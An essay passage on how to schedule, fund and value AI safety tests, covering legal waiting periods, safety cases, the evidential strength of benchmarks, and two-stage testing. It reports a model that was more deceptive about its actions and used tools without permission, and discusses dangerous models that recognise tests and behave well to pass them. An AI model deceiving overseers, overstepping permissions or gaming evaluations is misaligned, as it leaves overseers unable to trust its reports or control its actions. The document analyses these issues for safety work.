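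A testing team could follow the same principle if developers agreed to dates. Suppose major releases must start their tests within three weeks and routine ones within twelve. The team would book each new routine model near the end of its twelve weeks. If an earlier opening was still unclaimed when it arrived, the team would call a routine model forward to fill it. This would keep a reserve for major releases with almost no idle time, provided the routine models were ready when called. But unlike a patient, who can't get a scan result without the scan, a developer can usually launch without the test.

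### Making models wait

Priority can replace reservation only if someone can make a developer wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposed a legal minimum period for safety testing. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of a model. For a set number of days afterwards, the developer could use that version only for safety testing, even internally. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

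The rule would cover only models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, and developers that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. Routine updates would mostly be exempt, so the rule would in effect prioritize larger advances. Developers could keep training a model while an earlier version waited. The post argues that banning this would tempt them to submit fewer versions for testing. Without a ban, they could submit versions throughout training, so tests would happen earlier, but testers would get many more requests, mostly for very similar models.

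The queue example gives a rough idea of how long the period would need to be. The table shows how many tests would be complete by the end of that period.

| Waiting period | All models, first come, first served | Major releases, if they interrupt routine tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 11% | 32% |
| 14 days | 15% | 42% |
| 60 days | 51% | 90% |
| 90 days | 66% | 97% |

The figures for 10 and 14 days overstate how many tests would finish in time, because exponentially distributed test lengths include many very short tests. If every test took exactly three weeks, none would finish within either period. A 60-day period would be long enough for nearly all major releases if testers gave them priority, but for only about half of all models if testers took them in order of arrival. Waiting periods and priority therefore work much better together than alone.

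Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a short waiting period, though for a different purpose. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to produce better ones. Amodei recommended a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Testers would benefit from the extra days, but Anthropic's rule restricts only one use of a new model, so staff could still use it for other work.

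A waiting period would slow AI progress only modestly. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and Anthropic's 14 days by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day period would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day one by 37 days. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they don't confirm each other. The delays are short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. This is disappointing for people who want to slow AI down, but it means a developer could give testers two months without slowing its own research much.

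### What delay costs

Developers take even short delays seriously. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which Amodei called "very substantial". Lifland estimates that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could catch up.

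Anthropic adopted 14 days rather than the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommended, a gap that The Straits Times attributes to pressure from investors and rivals. Anthropic had gone public that month, and its shares had briefly fallen below their initial price of $83. They rose by about 8% on the morning of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have been alarmed, although one morning's trading is weak evidence. A company that waits alone also risks losing customers to one that doesn't. A legal requirement would remove that disadvantage among companies in the same country, but not between countries. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

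Delaying a release can also free up people for safety work. Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to safety work and, by Amodei's account, found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In the queueing formulas, a wait is pure loss and the number of testers is fixed. If a developer uses the time to move staff into testing, waiting increases testing capacity as well as demand for it.

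OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release rather than delaying it. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, writes that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help but did worse than its predecessor in two areas of OpenAI's internal tests. It was more deceptive about which actions it had and hadn't taken. It also continued tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The company turned to improving the safety of later, more capable models.

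The case counts against saving tests for a more important successor. A scheduler who judged models by their version numbers could easily have taken GPT-6.1 for a modest update to GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in September. If OpenAI had saved its testers for the next model, it might have released GPT-6.1 Astra with both faults. The case also suggests that a delay can be tolerable. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so customers waited at most about six weeks longer for an improved model. However, an outside evaluator that had kept October free for GPT-6.1 Astra would not have received it.

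### Waiting for time to pass, or for a convincing argument

A fixed waiting period ends on a known date. Under the main alternative, a developer can't release a model until it has convinced outside auditors with a safety case, which is an argument that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that this approach intervenes too late. The essay compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. The brakes may work more slowly than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is. Blocking deployment also doesn't prevent the model from being stolen.

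Westover also doubts that auditors can tell where the safe limit is. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to approve. Companies might then carry on as before, but with official approval. The rule could also discourage developers from running tests in which a model might misbehave, since a bad result could halt their work. Westover would prefer limits that don't depend on test results, such as a ban on using any model for AI research until six months after its creation.

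There are good arguments on the other side. Westover accepts that risk assessment should inform the pace of AI progress, and that auditors who are hard to convince might hold models back too long, which would delay AI's benefits and could let an adversary get ahead. But a fixed waiting period does not by itself stop a model that fails its tests. GPT-6.1 Astra would still have had its faults after 60 days, and it took a decision based on evidence to keep the model from the public.

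The choice also affects how much testing capacity is needed. If a model must pass before anyone can use it, a developer whose model fails will usually try to fix it and submit it again. In the queue example, if one test in ten ends in failure and the model rejoins the queue, the average wait before each test rises from nine weeks to 15. If one test in four ends in failure, repeat tests use up all the team's spare time and the queue grows without limit, even though developers produce no more models than before.

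## What does a test buy, and when is another slot worth paying for?

A safety test provides information, which has value only if some result would lead somebody to act differently, for example by withholding a model they had meant to release. An airline, by contrast, earns the fare as soon as it sells a seat. The worked examples so far gave each deep test a fixed value of 1 or 4, but a team can instead calculate the value from the decision that the test informs.

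### The release example

Suppose releasing a model brings a benefit of 10, releasing a dangerous model also does harm of 100, and withholding a model has a value of 0. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, releasing it has an expected value of 10 − 100p, so the developer should release it only if p is below 10%. A deep test catches 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones.

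If the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous and no test is available, the developer releases it, for an average value of 10 − 5 = 5. With a test, the developer releases the model only after a clean result. Safe models pass 95% of the time and dangerous ones 40% of the time, so the chance of a clean result is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.4, or 92.25%. The chance that the model is dangerous and passes is 2%. The average value with the test is 9.225 − 2 = 7.225, so the test adds about 2.2.

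When a model has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, most flags are false alarms. A flag raises that chance to only 5.7%, which is still below 10%. The test is therefore worth nothing, because the developer should release the model whatever the result.

If the chance of danger is 30%, the developer would withhold an untested model. A clean result lowers that chance to 15%, which is still too high for release, so the test is again worth nothing. If the test caught 90% of dangerous models instead of 60%, a clean result would lower the chance to 4%. The developer could then release the models that passed, and the test would be worth 6.95 − 3 = 3.95.

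| Chance of danger | Decision without a test | Value of a test that catches 60% | Value of a test that catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Release | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | Release | 2.23 | 3.58 |
| 10% | Either | 4.95 | 7.65 |
| 20% | Withhold | 0.40 | 5.80 |
| 30% | Withhold | 0 | 3.95 |
| 60% | Withhold | 0 | 0 |

Both tests are most valuable at 10%, where the developer has no reason to prefer either decision. The weaker test has some value between about 0.9% and 21%, and the stronger one between about 0.6% and 51%.

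### Why the riskiest model may not deserve the slot

The order in which to test models depends on both how likely each model is to be dangerous and how good the test is. A team with one slot and the weaker test would waste the slot if it ranked models by risk alone. It would test the model with a 30% chance of danger, which the developer should withhold anyway, instead of the one with a 5% chance, where the test is worth 2.2. With the stronger test, the riskier model is the slightly better choice.

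This example can produce the earlier values of 1 and 4. The weaker test is worth 1 for a model with a 2.75% chance of being dangerous and 4 for one with an 8.25% chance. But if the major release had a 30% chance of being dangerous, a slot reserved for it would be worth nothing.

The value of a test also depends on how much harm a disaster would do. If a dangerous model did harm worth 1,000 instead of 100, the developer should release a model only if the chance of danger was below 1%. The weaker test would then be worth 2.5 for the model with a 0.5% chance of danger and nothing for the one with a 5% chance, the reverse of the original result. Estimating this harm is difficult but may be possible. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise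 for the most severe AI risks.

So far the developer has weighed all the harm to the public. Suppose it expects to bear only 20 of the 100. It will then release any model with less than a 50% chance of being dangerous. If a model starts at 5%, a flag raises the chance to 39%, so the developer releases it anyway and the test changes nothing. If a model starts at 30%, the developer would release it untested, but a flag raises the chance to 84% and prevents the release. That test is worth 15.9 to the public. Ranking models by risk works much better when developers give little weight to public harm, so an evaluator needs some idea of what each developer would do without a test.

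A test can also lead to repairs. Suppose a developer can make any flagged model safe at a cost of 2. The weaker test is then worth 0.2 for a model with a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, 2.8 at 5% and 1.7 at 30%. Testing now has some value in all three cases, but it is still worth most for the model with a 5% chance.

Other people may also learn from the result. Cotra argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly because competing companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents. So a test that doesn't change one company's release could still improve another company's next one. The release example leaves out this benefit and anything the testers learn from practice.

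### What a clean result can prove

The 60% and 90% detection rates in the example were assumptions. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) shows how to calculate how strong the evidence from a clean result is. The calculation uses the odds that a model is dangerous, which are the chance that it is dangerous divided by the chance that it is safe. Kaur defines a test's "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result can shift those odds within a fixed testing budget.

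Suppose a benchmark sends n independent prompts to a model. A dangerous model gives a harmful answer to a share h of such prompts, and an acceptable model does so half as often. If no answer is harmful, the odds of danger are multiplied by

((1 − h) / (1 − h/2))^n.

When h is small, both kinds of model nearly always behave well, so the fraction is close to 1 and a clean result does little to distinguish them. The table applies Kaur's formulas to a benchmark with 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench.

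| Harmful answers from a dangerous model | Chance that it passes all 520 prompts | A clean result divides the odds of danger by | Prompts needed to divide the odds by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 14 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 1.3 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1.03 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 1.003 | 460,514 |

In the release example, a model with a 30% chance of being dangerous has odds of danger of 3 to 7. The developer needs odds of 1 to 9 or lower, so a clean result has to divide the model's odds by at least 3.9. The stronger test divides them by 9.5, but the weaker one divides them by only 2.4. The 520 prompts would be enough for a harm that appears once in 100 answers, but the developer would need about 2,700 for one that appears once in 1,000.

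Kaur applied the theory to eight evaluation suites, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. Seven had enough prompts to keep the chance of passing a dangerous model below 5% for harms at a rate of 1 in 100, but none did for harms at 1 in 1,000. Comparing two models is harder than putting a limit on one model's harm rate. If one model gave harmful answers 1% of the time and another 0.5% of the time, the suites would have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference. They would need about 3,700 prompts per model to reach the usual standard of 80%.

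The shortfall is greatest for rare catastrophic harms. At a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, developers would need almost 300,000 clean answers, more than 140 times the size of the largest suite, to keep the chance of wrongly passing a model below 5%. Kaur assumes a benchmark can feasibly contain at most 100,000 prompts. If the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result on a benchmark that size can't halve the odds that the model is dangerous. For such harms, Kaur advises developers to stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

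The audit depends on assumed harm rates, and Kaur doesn't claim to know which real dangers are this rare. The suites also measure different things; XSTest, for example, checks whether models refuse harmless requests. Real benchmarks may also be weaker than the formulas imply, because many prompts are variations on the same template. If each template produces 25 prompts and results within a template are slightly correlated, at 0.1, then 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 290 independent ones.

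Red-teaming can provide much stronger evidence than a benchmark if it separates dangerous models from safe ones. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a failure divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match this for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five independent failures would provide less evidence than one failure of the original campaign. Readers can't use the attack success rates that developers often publish to distinguish these cases, because those rates don't show how often an attack succeeds against acceptable models.

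A red-teamer who tries 100 attacks, each based on the last, has run one trial rather than 100. A second trial requires another person to start from the beginning. To find out how often their procedure catches dangerous models, testers also have to try it on a model they know is dangerous. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Without that result, a team can't tell whether its deep test is closer to the weaker or the stronger test in the release example.

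### One long test or two short ones?

Suppose a team can run either one long test that catches 90% of dangerous models or, with the same resources, two short tests that each catch 60%. Each test, long or short, wrongly flags 5% of safe models. The team can run the short tests on two different models that are equally likely to be dangerous, or have two testers examine the same model independently.

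| Chance of danger | One long test | Short tests of two models | Two short tests of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 3.58 | 4.45 | 2.85 |
| 10% | 7.65 | 9.90 | 6.68 |
| 20% | 5.80 | 0.80 | 4.34 |
| 30% | 3.95 | 0 | 2.00 |

Testing two models is best if the chance of danger is between about 2% and 13%, because the first 60% of detection is worth more than the last 30%. Above 13%, the team should concentrate on one model, because a short test is too weak to justify many releases. At 30%, one short test is worth nothing, but two independent short tests of the same model are worth 2.0, because only the pair provides enough evidence for a release. A scheduler that values each test separately would therefore reject both.

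These figures depend on how much more testers find with extra time, which varies with the task. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested AI agents on security tasks with different spending limits. The model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of hacking challenges when it could spend up to $0.80 on each, and 86.4% when it could spend $2.10. An evaluator who stopped at $0.80 would have underestimated its ability as an attacker. On a defensive task, investigating simulated attacks, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

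Even much deeper access may not settle a question. In September 2026, METR assessed how far Claude Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research, using remote access to the model, one main task and information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered the same version with far more internal information. But much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its main conclusions about risk, so other scientists can learn less than METR did.

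### A light test first

A team that can't test every model in depth can give them all a light test and save its slots for those that look worrying.

Suppose 20 models arrive, each with a 5% chance of being dangerous. A light test flags 70% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. A flag raises the chance of danger to 16%, and a pass lowers it to 2%. The team then runs the stronger deep test on the flagged models, 4.5 of them on average. The results below assume that the two tests make their mistakes independently.

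| Plan | Deep tests, on average | Total gain over releasing everything |
|---|---|---|
| Deep tests of models picked at random | 4.5 | 16 |
| Light test only, withholding every flagged model | 0 | 25 |
| Light test, then deep tests of flagged models | 4.5 | 55 |
| Deep tests of every model | 20 | 72 |

Two-stage testing gets about three quarters of the largest possible gain with fewer than a quarter of the deep tests. The deep test also clears most of the safe models that the light test flagged, so the developer can release them.

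However, a dangerous model that passes the light test never gets a deep one. In this example, the two stages together catch 63% of dangerous models, and improving the deep test can't raise that above 70%. If the light test flagged only 20% of dangerous models, the same share as of safe models, it would be no better than choosing models for the deep test at random.

The two-stage plan can also do worse than assigning deep tests at random. A dangerous model that recognised the light test might behave unusually well. If the light test flagged 5% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, the two-stage plan would gain about 2, while the same number of deep tests assigned at random would gain about 14. A team should therefore give some deep tests to models that passed the light one. This protects against a misleading light test and lets the team measure how often it misses dangerous models.

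A light test can also fail simply because the model refuses to take part. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on the hacking challenges in *Beyond Success Rate* because it refused all 117 attempts before using any tools. Kassianik and colleagues point out that this score reflects its safety filters and doesn't show that it lacks the ability. An attacker who got past those filters might find a very capable model. A scheduler should therefore record refusals separately from failures, and treat a model that refuses everything as untested for hacking ability.

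A pass mark set for one test may not suit another either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, finds that safety benchmarks differ in how many attacks they allow, what they count as a refusal and how they score answers, so it treats every safety score as dependent on the testing procedure. Scores of 98% from two developers could mean quite different things, so an evaluator who wants to rank their models should run the same light test on each.

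If dangerous models also recognise the deep test, more testing may not help. If half of them detect every test and behave well throughout, no combination of tests can catch more than the other half. Even if the tests never flagged a safe model, a clean result could then justify release only for models whose initial chance of danger was below about 18%. Kaur similarly argues that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it thinks it is being tested, that strategy limits how much information all the tests together can reveal. Testers would have to make their tests harder to recognise or find evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour under test.

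Cotra adds that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. A team has to guess the detection rate for this kind of danger, so any value it calculates for a slot will be very rough.

### The price of another slot

A team should pay for another slot if the most valuable test it would otherwise turn down is worth more than the slot costs. For example, if five models are waiting and the team has two slots for the weaker test, it should pay for a third slot if the third most valuable test is worth more than that slot costs.

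| Chance of danger | Value of testing | Priority by risk | Priority by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 1 | None |
| 12% | 4.04 | 2 | 1 |
| 8% | 3.86 | 3 | 2 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 5 | None |

If the team ranks models by the value of testing them, it will use its two slots on the models with a 12% and an 8% chance of danger, for a total value of 7.9. A third slot would go to the model with a 5% chance and add 2.23, so the team should buy it at any price below that, or about $223,000 if each unit stands for $100,000. A fourth slot would add nothing, even though two models would still be untested. A team that ranked models by risk would get only 4.04 from its two slots, and might wrongly conclude that it needed more testing capacity rather than a better ranking.

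When later models matter too, the value of another slot depends on the forecast. In the earlier example with six slots and an average of two major releases, suppose that exactly six routine releases come first. The team tests three of them and protects the other three slots for major releases. A seventh, eighth and ninth slot would each let it test another routine release, for a gain of 1. A tenth would be useful only if a fourth major release came, so it is worth 0.57, and an eleventh is worth 0.21. If a slot costs 0.8 in the same units, the team should buy three more.

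Teams that can hire help at short notice need a smaller reserve. If an emergency slot costs 2, a team that runs out of slots when a major release arrives can buy one and still gain the full 4, so keeping a slot free saves it only 2. It should then protect two slots instead of three. It should protect one if the price is 1.5, and none if the price is below about 1.16. Short-notice capacity is probably expensive for deep safety tests, because evaluators need experts who already have the right skills and access.

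Flexible scheduling can sometimes replace extra capacity. *Stochastic Load Balancing with Machine Reservations* (Alemán Espinosa, Garg and colleagues, 2026) studies jobs whose lengths are unknown in advance. If a manager reserves two identical machines for each job and picks one after learning all the lengths, the busiest machine's expected load stays within a constant factor of the best possible. An evaluator could reserve two teams for each model it expects to test, then choose one once it knows how long the tests will take, if both teams have the necessary expertise.

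The price rule also assumes that whoever pays for a slot cares about all of its benefits. METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, so the developer and the public benefited while METR and its donors paid part of the costs. An evaluator in that position may be unable to afford a slot that is well worth its price to society. This is an argument for public funding.

### How much can automation help?

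If AI systems did much of the testers' work, each slot would take less of the testers' time and reserving slots would matter less. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers were randomly assigned one of two AI models and had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

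If the same 1.8-fold speed-up applied to every part of a deep test, a team that could run six a year could run ten. With six routine releases and an average of two major ones, it could test all the routine ones and have four slots left, so it would not need to reserve any. But if only half the work sped up, the team could complete only seven tests. It would still need to turn away two routine releases, and would lose about 1.7 on average if it tested all six. The gain would also disappear if AI helped developers produce models faster by the same factor.

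Safety testing may speed up less than the programming task in the pilot, where a computer could measure success directly. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff judged only one set of designs, and later models may do better. For now, AI seems more useful for running tests than for deciding what to test, so automation should make light tests cheaper before it replaces the experts who design deep ones.

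Automated tests can be expensive too. *AutoformBench* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, reports that running nine models on 341 tasks cost $125,606. More than half of that went to the 125 tasks that at most one model could solve. Each attempt at those tasks cost about $58 on average, compared with $31 for the rest. Costs would probably follow a similar pattern on a safety benchmark with tasks at the edge of what models can do, because an agent that can't find a solution may keep trying until it reaches its limit. Evaluators still need the hard tasks, because those would reveal a new ability.

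Kaur's formula requires roughly 300,000 clean results for a harm rate of 1 in 100,000. At *AutoformBench*'s average of $41 per attempt, that would cost about $12 million for a single model. Short questions would cost far less to run, but someone would still have to write hundreds of thousands of truly different ones. For rare harms, evaluators would gain more from a test that sharply separates dangerous models from safe ones, but designing such a test is the kind of work METR found AI models weakest at.
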